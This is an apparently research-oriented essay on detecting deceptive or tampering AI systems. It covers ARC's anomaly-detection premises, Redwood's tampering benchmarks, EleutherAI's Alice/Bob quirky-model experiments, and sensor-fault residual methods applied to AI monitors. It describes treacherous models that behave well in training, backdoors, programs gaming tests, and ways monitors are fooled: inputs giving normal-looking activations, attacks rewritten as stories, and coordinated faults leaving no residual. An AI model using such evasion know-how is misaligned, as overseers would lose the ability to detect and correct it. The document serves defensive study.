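ARC acknowledges this kind of false alarm and considers it manageable. The operator can make the trusted set cleaner, which allows a smaller ε, or have the AI choose plans whose reasons occur about as often as they do in the trusted set. Still, the premise is safe only if every normal reason is more common in the trusted set than all the bad reasons combined.

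#### Tampering needs a different explanation

ARC supports this premise with the example of a skilful thief who, between two frames of video, swaps a diamond for a fake that reflects light in the same way. The picture normally stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms, but here it stays the same because the thief studied the diamond and built a match. Even if the replica were accurate to the last atom, the normal explanation would not apply, because the arrangement did not persist on its own.

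Whether two cases have different explanations depends on how detailed the explanations are. ARC imagines a model that wants to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. In training it predicts videos accurately because it needs to do so to survive, and after deployment it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. "It chose the output that best served its goal" explains both. ARC hopes that a more detailed explanation would separate them, because the answers depend on what the model believes about the video in training and on its strategy in the rebellion. But more detail also splits normal behaviour into more reasons, as with the guard's 59 tactics. A detector needs enough detail to distinguish treachery from honesty, but not so much that it distinguishes one honest method from another, and the essay gives no general rule for finding that level.

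A network might also predict both cases with one general procedure. If it traced how light reaches each camera, without a separate step for whether the diamond was there, it would process a photograph in front of the lens with the same computation as a real diamond. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment how often networks use separate mechanisms. ARC recommended starting with backdoors, which provide a second mechanism by design. This makes the test clear but less natural than the cases that matter most.

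#### A harmless new explanation

An operator cannot infer tampering just because a normal reading has a new explanation, since harmless behaviour sometimes has one too. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault in any trusted case, and the AI then stops a thief with a clever defence. The camera accurately shows that the diamond is safe, but it is safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted set. A sensitive detector would flag this defence just as it would flag a photograph placed in front of the lens. ARC considers this a more severe problem than rare normal reasons, and doubts that anyone can solve it with a single sensor.

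Adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, may solve this problem. In the trusted set, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond being in place. That is still why they agree after a clever defence. After a theft with tampering, each sensor looks normal because of what the thief did to that particular sensor.

ARC suggests searching for explanations that account for the sensors' agreement on trusted data and for each sensor's reading separately on the new input. Among these, the test uses the one that explains the least of the agreement on the new input. In the defence case, even that explanation has to rely on the diamond being safe, so it also explains the agreement. In the theft case, it can attribute each reading to the thief's actions and leave the agreement unexplained, so the operator would flag only the theft.

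ARC had mostly put this idea aside in 2022 because its success depends on how researchers end up defining explanations. The practical alternative is to treat every alarm as a request for review. That may be acceptable for catching a deceptive system, but it makes the AI slow to use anything it has newly worked out.

#### Detection without understanding

A detector could in principle record which parts of a network account for its output on trusted cases, then flag cases where other parts account for it, without anyone identifying what those parts do. But this requires a working definition of "account for", and ARC did not have an adequate one in 2022. It was developing heuristic arguments, which are explanations that are weaker than proofs and can be overturned by new considerations. ARC acknowledged a good chance that nobody would be able to find these explanations even with a definition.

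Most experiments have used a simpler method, in which researchers collect activations on trusted cases, describe them statistically, and flag activations that fit the description badly. As Keenan and colleagues note, these detectors all depend on the assumption that an abnormal mechanism leaves a detectable pattern in the activations. This assumption is stronger than the premise it replaces, because two explanations could differ while the activations look much the same.

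### Redwood's tampering benchmarks

Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, built the first substantial tests of whether a detector could separate real successes from faked ones. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets in which each example has several measurements and a hidden true outcome.

| Task | Measurements | Hidden truth | Trusted examples |
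|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed description of a vault's contents in a short Python program | The diamond is still in the vault | Programs built from 29 simple templates |
| Generated stories | An auditor's findings from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | A company run by an AI made its target profit | Stories in simple language from a narrower set of prompts |
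| Text properties | Whether an edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and film references | The original text met a certain condition | Texts without edits that imitate the relevant ones |
| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 test cases | The program is correct | Functions of at most four lines, with misleading passes removed |

In the trusted examples, every measurement matched the truth. The untrusted examples also contained fake positives, in which all measurements looked good but the outcome was bad. One program was supposed to add two numbers but returned twice the first, and it passed the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. In one vault, a thief took the diamond and left a rock of equal hardness, while other code rewrote the functions that reported the vault's shine and description.

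The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, including faked ones, and then tried to turn each model into a detector without using ground-truth labels for any untrusted example. They scored the detectors by AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks real positives above fake ones.

Two of the techniques rely on different assumptions. Some tampering fails and leaves the measurements in disagreement, as when a thief defeats the hardness check but not the other two. One probe learned to tell these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, in the hope that it would also detect tampering that succeeded. A "dirtiness" probe learned to separate trusted positives from all untrusted positives. It relies on fake successes being stranger than real ones, as anomaly detection generally does.

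On the vault task, four techniques beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of how well these techniques did. Their discussion of results puts all of them far below a model trained on the true answers, but a summary table describes them as close to it. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best but was still far from perfect. It also beat the baselines on text properties. On function correctness, no technique gave a significant improvement.

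Function correctness was the task closest to a problem software developers already have, so the failure there is discouraging. However, the models were also poor at predicting the task's measurements, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual test results compared with 0.97 for the vault. Even models trained on the true answers did badly. A model that can't predict which tests a program will pass probably has little internal information about why a faulty program passes them.

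The benchmarks were early and artificial. The researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves instead of training an AI that tampered, and they used models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. One reader, responding to a LessWrong post on *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, argued that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do. The reader also argued that measurement tampering is not clearly distinct from specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but not the intent. The first objection would also limit ARC's two-sensor test, which needs measurements that depend on the outcome by separate routes.

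Research since then has mostly studied cases in which the model itself has two ways of producing an answer. Keenan and colleagues write that there is still little work on the general problem and much more on backdoors.

### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, December 2023) describes 96 "quirky" models, each trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a fixed, unreliable rule when it contained the name Bob. The researchers, at EleutherAI and the University of Washington, made the models by training each of eight base models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions.

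In the geography questions, Alice says whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. Bob says yes if the city's longitude is greater than zero, meaning that it lies east of Greenwich. They disagree about New York, but both say yes for Tokyo, and nothing in Bob's answer shows that he used the wrong coordinate. His answer about Tokyo is a simple example of a mechanistic anomaly because the wrong process produced a correct output.

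The detector used no examples of Bob. Mallen and colleagues took the easiest quarter of Alice's questions as the trusted set and trained a probe at every layer to predict the answer. Each question then had a list of probe outputs, one per layer. The researchers computed the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. They scored every new list x by its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

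d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

This distance is large when x differs from the average in a way that is rare in the trusted set. Suppose there are only two probes, and their outputs each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second is much larger because the outputs have opposite signs, which was rare in trusted cases, even though each output is unremarkable by itself.

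The test compared the hardest quarter of Alice's questions with the hardest quarter of Bob's. Difficulty changed between training and testing for both, so the detector had to respond to Bob but not to the change in difficulty. Mallen and colleagues repeated the test with seven kinds of probe on eleven of the question sets. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. Scores reached 1 on several arithmetic tasks but were lower, between 0.69 and 0.90, on questions about capitals, authors and school science, where the models had not learned to behave very differently for the two names.

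These results seemed to support all three premises, but a detector could have scored perfectly by responding to a name, because every trusted prompt included "Alice" and every anomalous one included "Bob". In a later version, EleutherAI used 16 names for Alice's way of answering and 16 for Bob's, with four of Alice's names in the trusted set and the other twelve in the test. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports that the extra names did not improve detection on any task except modular addition, and often made it much worse.

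### Single cases and batches

An operator can judge each case as it arrives, which EleutherAI calls the "online" setting, or wait and examine many together, which it calls "offline". An online detector can use only the trusted set and the current case. An offline detector can also use a collection of untrusted cases, though nobody has labelled which are abnormal.

The best batch method, quantum entropy, looks for directions in which the untrusted activations vary more than the trusted ones did. If Bob's way of answering pushes many cases in the same direction, the detector gives that direction extra weight. A detector that examines one case at a time cannot find it.

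In EleutherAI's first tests with varied names, on the open model Mistral 7B, the best single-case method was Mahalanobis distance applied directly to activations, with an average AUROC of 0.87. Quantum entropy, which scores cases as a batch, reached 0.94. The advantage of using a batch would probably be smaller in deployment, because abnormal cases were common in the test batches and Bob had only one unusual strategy per task. If misbehaviour is rare, or takes a new form each time, a batch contains no large group of similar abnormal cases to find. Waiting for a batch also means missing the chance to stop the first harmful act.

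One result from Johnston and colleagues (2025) supports the basic idea. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.79 where their answers would differ, so it was not simply responding to wrong answers.

### Weaker results on Llama

EleutherAI had kept a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of its early experiments so that it could test the methods on it later. On Llama, quantum entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 and the Mahalanobis detector had 0.74. The table gives a selection of Johnston and colleagues' results by task. It covers only single-case detectors, with each detector's scores combined across layers, and shows the average and best scores among them.

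| Task | Mistral average | Mistral best | Llama average | Llama best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| School science | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

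The best scores overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the researchers identified those scores using labels that an operator wouldn't have. Some of the low scores understate the detectors' ability. On hemisphere, sentence implication and school science, Llama never properly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was little abnormal behaviour to find. School science was also flawed because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" among the easy questions and "false" among the hard ones.

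City population and sentiment are better evidence of failure, because Llama did learn two behaviours on each. The population questions also had a severe imbalance between easy and hard answers, but one Mistral detector still reached 0.99. The best single-case detector on Llama reached only 0.58. EleutherAI described Llama as "unambiguously quirky", though less so than Mistral. It concluded that these methods would not reliably detect some abnormal behaviour of practical importance that a model could develop, and then gave the work lower priority.

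Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. They suggest the methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but high-stakes use would need better detectors and more realistic tests. They could not tell whether stronger models are generally harder to monitor in this way, because they compared only two.

### Dependence on separation

The scores followed a simple property of the activations. Take the average activation for Alice's questions at one layer, μ_A, and the average for Bob's, μ_B. Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the two groups were, relative to the overall spread:

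S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the two groups combined, and Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the numbers in the activation. If the averages are 2 units apart and the total variance is 400, S is 4/400, or 0.01. No detector performed well when S was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. School science, with its reversed answers, was the main exception. Llama showed less separation than Mistral.

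This is partly to be expected of the Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance from the trusted average, but more elaborate methods had the same limit. Johnston and colleagues tried the local outlier factor, which compares a case with its nearest trusted neighbours, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a larger set of features. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of these methods correlated with those of the Mahalanobis detector at 0.97 and 0.99. EleutherAI also used a normalising flow, a network that reshapes activations into a simpler distribution, and got almost the same results as with the original activations.

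Running all of these detectors side by side would therefore add little protection, because when one performed poorly on a task, the others usually did too, and for the same reason. Attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, were somewhat more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. They were worse overall but sometimes did slightly better than chance where activations gave no signal. Simply combining attribution and activation features did not raise the average score.

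The results weaken the premise that a detector can detect a different explanation without anyone understanding it. On some Llama tasks, the model had been trained to use two rules, so the explanations did differ, but the activations differed too little for the detectors to tell them apart. A model's choice of rule may affect only a small part of its activations, while the topic and wording of the question account for most of the variation. A statistical description of normal activations does not show which small differences matter.

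An operator also cannot check in advance whether the separation is large enough, because computing S requires examples of the abnormal behaviour, which the method is meant to do without. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's output scores as a substitute that needs no such examples, but it explained only about 21% of the variation in S. A high AUROC on planted anomalies shows that those anomalies were well separated, but it does not establish whether future ones will be.

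Attackers can make this problem worse by crafting inputs that produce harmful behaviour but normal-looking activations. Keenan and colleagues cite such attacks as their reason for using functional attribution, which tests whether trusted examples can account for an output without comparing activations.

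## Residuals and redundant measurements

A reading on its own gives no sign of whether it is correct, so engineers who run chemical plants and aircraft use residuals to check their sensors. If y is the observed signal and ŷ is the value predicted for it, the residual is

r = y − ŷ

Ideally, the residual is zero while everything works. In practice, sensor noise and errors in the predictive model make it nonzero, as Jung (2019) notes in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*. Engineers therefore set a threshold or watch for a lasting change in the residual's usual range.

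The prediction must use information other than the reading it checks. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (Cao, Niazi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to do this. Hardware redundancy means installing several sensors for the same quantity and comparing them, which adds equipment and maintenance costs. Analytical redundancy means checking a measurement against a value computed from other measurements, without a duplicate sensor. For example, if 5 litres of water flow into a tank every minute and 3 flow out, the tank should gain 2 litres a minute. Any difference between that and the change shown by the tank's only level gauge is a residual.

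### Observers

In control engineering, an observer is an algorithm that runs a model of the system alongside the real one. It predicts the next reading from past data, then uses the residual to correct its estimate. Cao and colleagues cite a 1975 paper on instrument malfunctions in control systems as an early use of observers to detect faults.

For a tank whose true level is x, a simple observer updates its estimate x̂ at each time step t by

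x̂ₜ₊₁ = x̂ₜ + (rise expected from the flows) + k(yₜ − x̂ₜ)

The number k, between 0 and 1, sets how far the observer moves its estimate toward each new reading. Without this correction, small errors in the flow measurements would add up until the estimate was useless. But the correction also lets a faulty reading into the estimate. Suppose the true level stays at 10, k is 0.5, and the gauge starts to read 12. The first residual is 2. The observer then raises its estimate to 11, so the next residual is 1, followed by 0.5 and 0.25. Within a few steps, the estimate is close to 12 and the alarm stops. With k at 0.01, the residual would still be 1.81 after ten steps, but the observer would correct errors in its estimate just as slowly.

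Cao and colleagues saw this effect in a simulation of ten coupled oscillators, five of which had sensors, using an observer built from neural networks. When a sensor failed abruptly, they could identify it at once. When they added a smooth, gradual error to one sensor, the observer followed the false readings, the residual shrank, and they could not tell which sensor was at fault. Their account is inconsistent on whether they detected the fault at all.

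### Three sensors of one quantity

Three thermometers, A, B and C, are in the same water bath and read 10.0, 10.1 and 13.0 degrees. The simplest prediction for each reading is the mean of all three, 11.03. An alternative is the mean of the other two, so a sensor's own reading doesn't affect its prediction.

| Sensor | Reading | Residual from the mean of all three | Mean of the other two | Residual from that mean | Gap between the other two |
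|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | −1.03 | 11.55 | −1.55 | 2.9 |
| B | 10.1 | −0.93 | 11.50 | −1.40 | 3.0 |
| C | 13.0 | +1.97 | 10.05 | +2.95 | 0.1 |

C has the largest residual, but A and B have sizeable ones too. All three sensors would trigger an alarm set at a threshold of 0.5, although A and B differ by only 0.1. The residuals of A and B are large because C's bad reading shifted the mean. An error of size e in one of three sensors moves the mean by e/3, so the faulty sensor's residual changes by 2e/3 and each of the others by −e/3. If C should have read 10.05, its error is 2.95, which changes the residuals of A and B by about −0.98 each.

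Leaving out each sensor in turn multiplies every residual by 1.5, so their order doesn't change. The useful evidence is in the last column, which shows that the remaining pair still disagrees by about 3 degrees when A or B is left out, but agrees when C is left out. A single fault explains all three readings only if it is in C.

If all three thermometers were calibrated against the same faulty standard, each of the original readings might be 3 higher. The readings would then be 13.0, 13.1 and 16.0, and the mean would rise to 14.03. The residuals would still be −1.03, −0.93 and +1.97, and the gaps between pairs would also stay the same. The comparison would still identify C, but it would not reveal the error that all three share.

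### Faults that leave no residual

The same limit applies to sensors of different quantities. Write the readings as a list y, the true state of the system as a list x, and the errors as a list f. Leaving out random noise,

y = Hx + f

where the matrix H describes what each sensor would read in each state if it worked. For the three thermometers, x is one temperature and H is a column of three ones.

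An operator who doesn't know x can estimate it by least squares, which picks the state whose predicted readings come closest to the real ones. The residuals are then

r = y − Hx̂ = Py, with P = I − H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. Multiplying out gives PH = 0, so r = Pf, which does not depend on the true state. If the error has the form f = Hc for some c, then r = PHc = 0. Such a fault leaves no residual because y = Hx + Hc = H(x + c), which is exactly what working sensors would read if the system were in the state x + c.

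The errors need not be equal. Suppose two pipes carry 4 and 6 litres a minute into a third, and each pipe has a meter. The readings should be 4, 6 and 10. If only the first meter is wrong and it reads 5, the first two readings no longer add up to the third. If the first reads 5 and the third reads 11, the readings do add up, and they are the same as those from a plant in which the first pipe really carries 5 litres a minute.

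A better algorithm can't find such a fault, because it would receive the same numbers in both situations. The operator needs more information, such as another measurement or the knowledge that the state x + c is impossible. Knowing how fast the state can change can also help. If the temperature of the bath cannot rise 3 degrees in a second, an observer will produce a residual at the moment a shared error suddenly appears, but not if the error grows slowly.

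In the pipe example, two faults would leave no residual only if their effects matched exactly. That seldom happens by accident unless the faults share a cause, but someone who knows how the operator compares the meters can create such a match deliberately.

### Detection and isolation

Detection means establishing that a fault exists, and isolation means finding where it is. If two thermometers in the same bath read 10 and 13, at least one is wrong, but the readings alone are not enough to tell which.

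The number of independent checks is usually the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. If two pipes merge into a third and each has a meter, there are three measurements and two unknown flows, so the only check is whether the first two readings add up to the third. If the meters read 5, 6 and 10, the total is off by 1, and any one of the three could be wrong. Identifying a single faulty meter generally takes at least two checks. Three thermometers measuring the same unknown temperature provide two.

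The same count applies to satellite navigation. A receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains that four satellites are enough for a position, a fifth may reveal that something is wrong, and a sixth may make it possible to identify the faulty satellite. Detection and identification also depend on the satellites' positions. For one type of landing approach, with 21 working satellites and the deliberately degraded civilian signal of the time, the report estimated that detection would be available 70.7% of the time and identification 38.3%. Adding the aircraft's barometric altimeter raised these figures to 90.8% and 80.9%, more than doubling the availability of identification.

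To isolate faults in a plant with many parts, engineers build several residuals, each depending on only some of the parts. A fault in part i can be isolated from a fault in part j if some residual depends on i but not on j. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, a 2025 paper, presents this as a matrix, in which a mark in row i and column j means that j remains a possible explanation when i is the true fault. Engineers can derive the matrix from the plant's structure before any fault occurs.

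Jung tested this approach on a simulation of two connected water tanks, with seven residuals computed by neural networks. The networks learned only from fault-free data, but the layout of the tanks determined each network's inputs. A simulated leak in the first tank clearly shifted two residuals. Both depended on that tank's water balance and the sensor on its outflow, which left those two as candidates for the fault. A blocked pipe also left two candidates, the pipe itself and a level gauge. In each case, one candidate was a physical part and the other was a sensor, so the residuals could not show whether the system or the instrument was at fault.

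Jung could have shortened these lists by ruling out every part on which an unchanged residual depended, but a missing alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm when the predictor is imperfect. For the leak, this rule would have correctly cleared the outflow sensor. But another residual that should have responded to the leak did not, perhaps because its network was too inaccurate, so the rule would also have cleared the leaking tank.

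*AI Space Cortex*, a 2025 paper on an experimental system for space robots, describes the same difficulty. The system's monitor can narrow a fault down only to an "ambiguity group". One such group contains the model of the robot's movement and the sensor at the end of its arm. When a fault falls in this group, the monitor marks both as faulty.

### Conditions for a majority comparison

In a majority comparison, an operator might, for example, compare three thermometers and trust the two that agree. This method requires sensors that measure the same quantity, or a reliable model that converts their readings into a common one. The operator also needs to know how much working sensors normally differ, since a gap of 0.1 degrees counts as agreement only if ordinary noise is about that large.

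Most importantly, the working sensors must outnumber any faulty ones that could agree with each other. Suppose A correctly reads 10.0, while B and C share an error and read 13.0 and 13.1. Leaving out A removes the disagreement, so the method identifies A as the faulty sensor. To outvote k faulty sensors that agree, an operator needs k + 1 working ones, or 2k + 1 in total. Having 2k + 1 sensors offers no protection if one cause can disable most of them together.

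Fu and Yan (2024) make a similar point about learned predictors in *One Masked Model is All You Need for Sensor Fault Detection*. They write that the usual kinds of network fail if more than half of the sensors are faulty. In that case, they advise operators to raise an alarm and investigate instead of estimating what the sensors should have read.

### Neural networks at a petrochemical plant

In *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019), Haldimann, Guerriero and colleagues at the engineering company ABB tested learned residuals on 185,444 observations from eight sensors at a petrochemical plant. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next, on about two-thirds of the data. It learned to predict the next reading of all eight sensors from earlier ones. The data contained no labelled faults,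 so they created faults by adding a constant offset to a sensor's readings.

For detection, they combined the eight residuals into one number and counted how often it exceeded a threshold in a batch of 60 readings. They accepted a false alarm in about one batch in ten. For isolation, they added up each sensor's residuals over a further period and selected the sensor with the largest total.

The contamination from the thermometer example also occurred here, where it is called "smearing". Because the network predicts each sensor partly from the others, a wrong reading distorts the predictions for working sensors. A network can weight its inputs unevenly, so the faulty sensor may not have the largest residual. In one illustration, the method selected the wrong sensor until the offset reached about 15% of the faulty sensor's average reading.

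Haldimann and colleagues reduced smearing by adding a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (average size of the covariances between predictions)

The penalty discourages the network from making predictions that rise and fall together, and λ sets its strength. In the illustration, the penalty lowered the offset needed for correct isolation from 15% to about 5%. But it also made the predictions less accurate, which worsened detection. Two networks were therefore trained, one without the penalty to detect faults and one with it to isolate them.

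In the main test, Haldimann and colleagues ran 100 trials, each with an offset of 5% to 30% in one randomly chosen sensor. The pair of networks identified the right sensor in 83% of them. Most of the failures probably came from one of the eight sensors, whose faults the system could not detect anywhere in that range, perhaps because its normal readings varied in a complicated way. That limited the expected accuracy to 87.5%, and they put their success on the other seven sensors at about 95%. For a plant operator, 83% is the relevant figure, because the eighth sensor can fail too.

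When two or three of the eight sensors were faulty, checking every possible combination would have meant testing 255 hypotheses. The researchers instead corrected the most suspicious sensor's readings by the estimated offset, kept it on the list of faults only if the remaining residual fell, and then moved on to the next sensor. The overlap between their list and the true one (the number of sensors on both lists divided by the number on either) averaged 83.3%.

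These results are good, but the study included only constant offsets, which are an easy kind of fault. Real sensors also drift, stick and fail intermittently. Haldimann and colleagues warn that a plant running in a way that was absent from the training data can look as if it has a faulty sensor.

Two later studies tried to limit smearing in other ways. Fu and Yan trained a network to predict sensors hidden from it, so that a suspect sensor cannot influence its own prediction. On data from an industrial test installation, this network detected a large offset in a temperature sensor, about half of the sensor's normal range, with an AUROC of 0.90. A network that predicted all sensors from past readings scored 0.23. For a pressure sensor with an offset of about a tenth of its range, the first network scored only 0.63 and the second 0.54.

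*Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (Ghanipoor, Murguia and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate network for each of four sensors on a simulated vehicle. Each network had to output the error in its own sensor and ignore errors in the others. The design provably limits how much a network can respond to a fault in another sensor. It sets a higher limit for faults in the network's own sensor but guarantees no minimum response, so a network could satisfy both guarantees and still miss its own sensor's fault. In 1,000 simulated tests, the networks' average errors were small. But the training faults affected only two of the sensors, so the low errors of the other two networks are weak evidence that they can isolate faults in their own sensors.

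### Activations as sensor readings

Activations and probe scores are also readings, so an operator can calculate residuals for them. If a monitor predicts the score of a probe at layer 20 from activations at other layers, a large residual shows that the usual relationship no longer holds, but not which signal is wrong. Contamination can also spread the residual over several layers. The result about f = Hc still applies, because it depends only on the algebra. For activations, which are not simple sums of a few unknowns, the equivalent is that false readings leave no residual if some normal state would produce the same set of readings.

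A plant engineer can write down that the water flowing into a tank, minus the water flowing out, equals the change in the amount of water in the tank, but nobody has a similar equation for what the activations of a well-behaved model should be. The network's own code does determine every activation from the input and the weights, but running it a second time gives the same numbers whether the model is behaving well or badly. A residual between the two runs could reveal a hardware error or a corrupted weights file, but it would not reveal a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights that both runs use.

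The operator therefore has to learn the prediction from a trusted set, and faces the problem that Haldimann and colleagues describe. A petrochemical plant has a limited number of ways of running normally, but users of a language model keep sending new kinds of request, and each can produce a residual without any misbehaviour.

Activations at different layers of a transformer also share a source, because every layer works on the same input and adds to the same residual stream. Signals from these layers are more like three displays connected to one thermometer than three separate thermometers. Suppose three probes at different layers, all trained on the same labelled prompts, give an attack scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.91. A user rewrites the attack as a story, and the scores fall to 0.30, 0.28 and 0.31. The differences between the probes haven't changed, so comparing them would not reveal the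 rewritten attack. It would reveal that one probe had become stale after an update, provided that the update affected the others less.

The terms x and f also play different roles in a model than in a plant. In a plant, engineers looking for a faulty sensor treat the state x as legitimate, whatever it is, and search for the error f. When a model misbehaves, the abnormality may lie in x, the model's internal state, while every probe reads that state correctly. The readings are then consistent and the residuals small, which is evidence that the probes work but not that the model is behaving well.

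The altimeter helped satellite receivers because air pressure does not depend on satellites. For an AI system, the closest equivalent is a record that the model's computation does not produce, such as network traffic logged on a separate machine. If the activations look like those of a model summarising a document while the log shows it connecting to an outside server, the two conflict, and the operator has a reason to investigate. The comparison is useful only if the model cannot alter the log. It also requires a rule for which activations normally go with which actions. No equation gives this rule, so the operator has to learn it from examples.

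## Learned substitutes for a missing or doubtful signal

A substitute predictor is a learned model that estimates what a missing or doubtful signal should be. The operator trains it on past cases where the signal was available and trustworthy, using other measurements of the same cases as inputs.

A monitor can apply its threshold to a learned estimate of a signal when the actual reading is unavailable, or use the residual, the difference between the reading and the estimate, when it has both. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) describes a robot monitor that uses residuals. A learned model predicts the robot's next state from its recent history and current action, and a large difference between the predicted and observed states counts towards an alarm.

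A developer might test a chatbot with an activation probe, then deploy it through a provider that returns only text, where the probe cannot run. The test records pair each conversation with a probe score, so the developer can train a second model to estimate the score from the text. But the estimate can only reflect information in the text. If an update changes the chatbot's activations but not its answers, the real probe's score might change, while the estimate will stay the same.

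### Virtual sensors

Engineers call a stand-in of this kind a virtual sensor. Some quantities are easy to measure on a test bench but too expensive to measure in every unit sold. Engineers record such a quantity on the bench together with cheaper signals, then train a predictor to estimate it from those signals. *A Machine-Learning Approach to Synthesize Virtual Sensors for Parameter-Varying Systems* (Masti, Bernardini and Bemporad, 2021) applied this method to a simulated lithium-ion battery, estimating its state of charge (the fraction of its capacity still available) from the voltage and current at its terminals.

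The method fits a few simple linear models to the bench data, each describing the system near one value of the hidden quantity. One might describe the battery at about 80% charge and another at about 20%. Each model has its own observer, which runs in parallel with the others and predicts the voltage. The observer whose model best suits the battery's present state tends to make the smallest errors. A small neural network estimates the charge from the pattern of errors and the raw signals.

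Masti and colleagues compared their virtual sensor with an extended Kalman filter, a standard observer for nonlinear systems, which used the battery's equations. The filter removed noise better but responded more slowly to changes. The virtual sensor didn't need the equations, which matters for AI systems because nobody has such equations for them.

Sofge (2007), in *Virtual Sensor Based Fault Detection and Classification on a Plasma Etch Reactor*, used virtual sensors for both purposes on one machine, which cuts circuit patterns into silicon wafers with an electrically charged gas. Factories usually measure the finished wafers only after a whole batch, if at all, so a fault can spoil many wafers before anyone notices. Sofge estimated two of these wafer measurements from the reactor's own sensors, the light given off by the gas, and the radio-frequency power. The estimates of one measurement,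 the loss of an oxide layer, were accurate to within about 6–7% of its range in the training data.

Other virtual sensors on the reactor estimated the machine's settings, such as power and gas flow, so that an operator could compare them with the settings in the recipe. A mismatch would mean that the process had drifted or that an instrument was wrong. Sofge reports how accurate these estimates were but not how often they caught real faults.

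### Following the system or expecting normality

A substitute signal should be accurate when the system behaves abnormally, since the operator most wants to know about those cases. One wafer in Sofge's test set had an unusually large oxide loss at one position, and the virtual sensor predicted that loss well. An operator who compared the estimate with an acceptable limit would have noticed the problem.

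If the factory had also had a working oxide gauge, an operator who looked only at the difference between the gauge and the virtual sensor would have missed the bad wafer. The virtual sensor's prediction followed the wafer's actual condition, so it would have agreed with the gauge and left a small residual. The comparison could still reveal a broken gauge.

An operator looking for instrument faults therefore needs a predictor that follows the system into abnormal states and ignores the instrument's errors. Using residuals to find abnormal behaviour in the system requires a predictor that keeps giving the value normal behaviour would have produced. A predictor that does one of these jobs well may be useless for the other, even though both kinds look equally accurate on normal data.

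### The general form and its gap

Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller (2025), in *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection*, give a general form for detectors that expect normality:

score(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖

Here x is a case, g is a chosen target pattern, and f is a learned function that approximates g on normal data. Suppose every normal case has two equal measurements, x₀ = x₁. Then setting f(x) = x₀ and g(x) = x₁ gives a score of zero for normal cases and a positive score whenever the measurements differ. For a substitute predictor, g(x) is the observed signal and f(x) is the estimate, so the score is the size of the residual.

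Training adjusts f to minimise the sum of the scores over the normal training cases. Abnormal cases are not in this sum, so the objective does not push their scores up. Suppose normal data follow y = x for x between 0 and 1. The rule ŷ = x has a training loss of zero, but so does a rule that gives ŷ = x up to 1 and ŷ = 4x − 3 beyond it, so the training data give no reason to prefer either. For an abnormal case with x = 2 and y = 5, the first rule predicts 2 and gives a score of 3, while the second predicts 5 and gives a score of 0.

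Klüttermann and colleagues therefore add five conditions that a good detector of this type should meet:

- The target pattern has a similar size for all inputs, so that an input does not get a high score just for being large.
- Repeated training runs give detectors of similar quality.
- Training cannot settle on a trivial solution, which gives nearly the same output for every input.
- Reasonable changes to the settings make little difference to performance.
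- The learned function is flexible enough to approximate any continuous pattern.

These conditions rule out some common failures, but a detector could meet all five and still give a low score to a particular anomaly. They also conflict with popular designs such as the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, with the reconstruction error as the score. An autoencoder's performance depends heavily on how far it compresses the input, and the right amount is hard to choose without labelled anomalies.

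Their own design, DEAN, uses the simplest possible target, training 100 small networks to output 1 for every normal case. For a new case, it measures how far each output is from that network's average output on the training data, raises these distances to the ninth power, and averages them. The high power gives most weight to the networks that deviate furthest. A network that has learned to output 1 for everything always has a distance of zero, so it adds nothing to the score and does little harm among 99 others.

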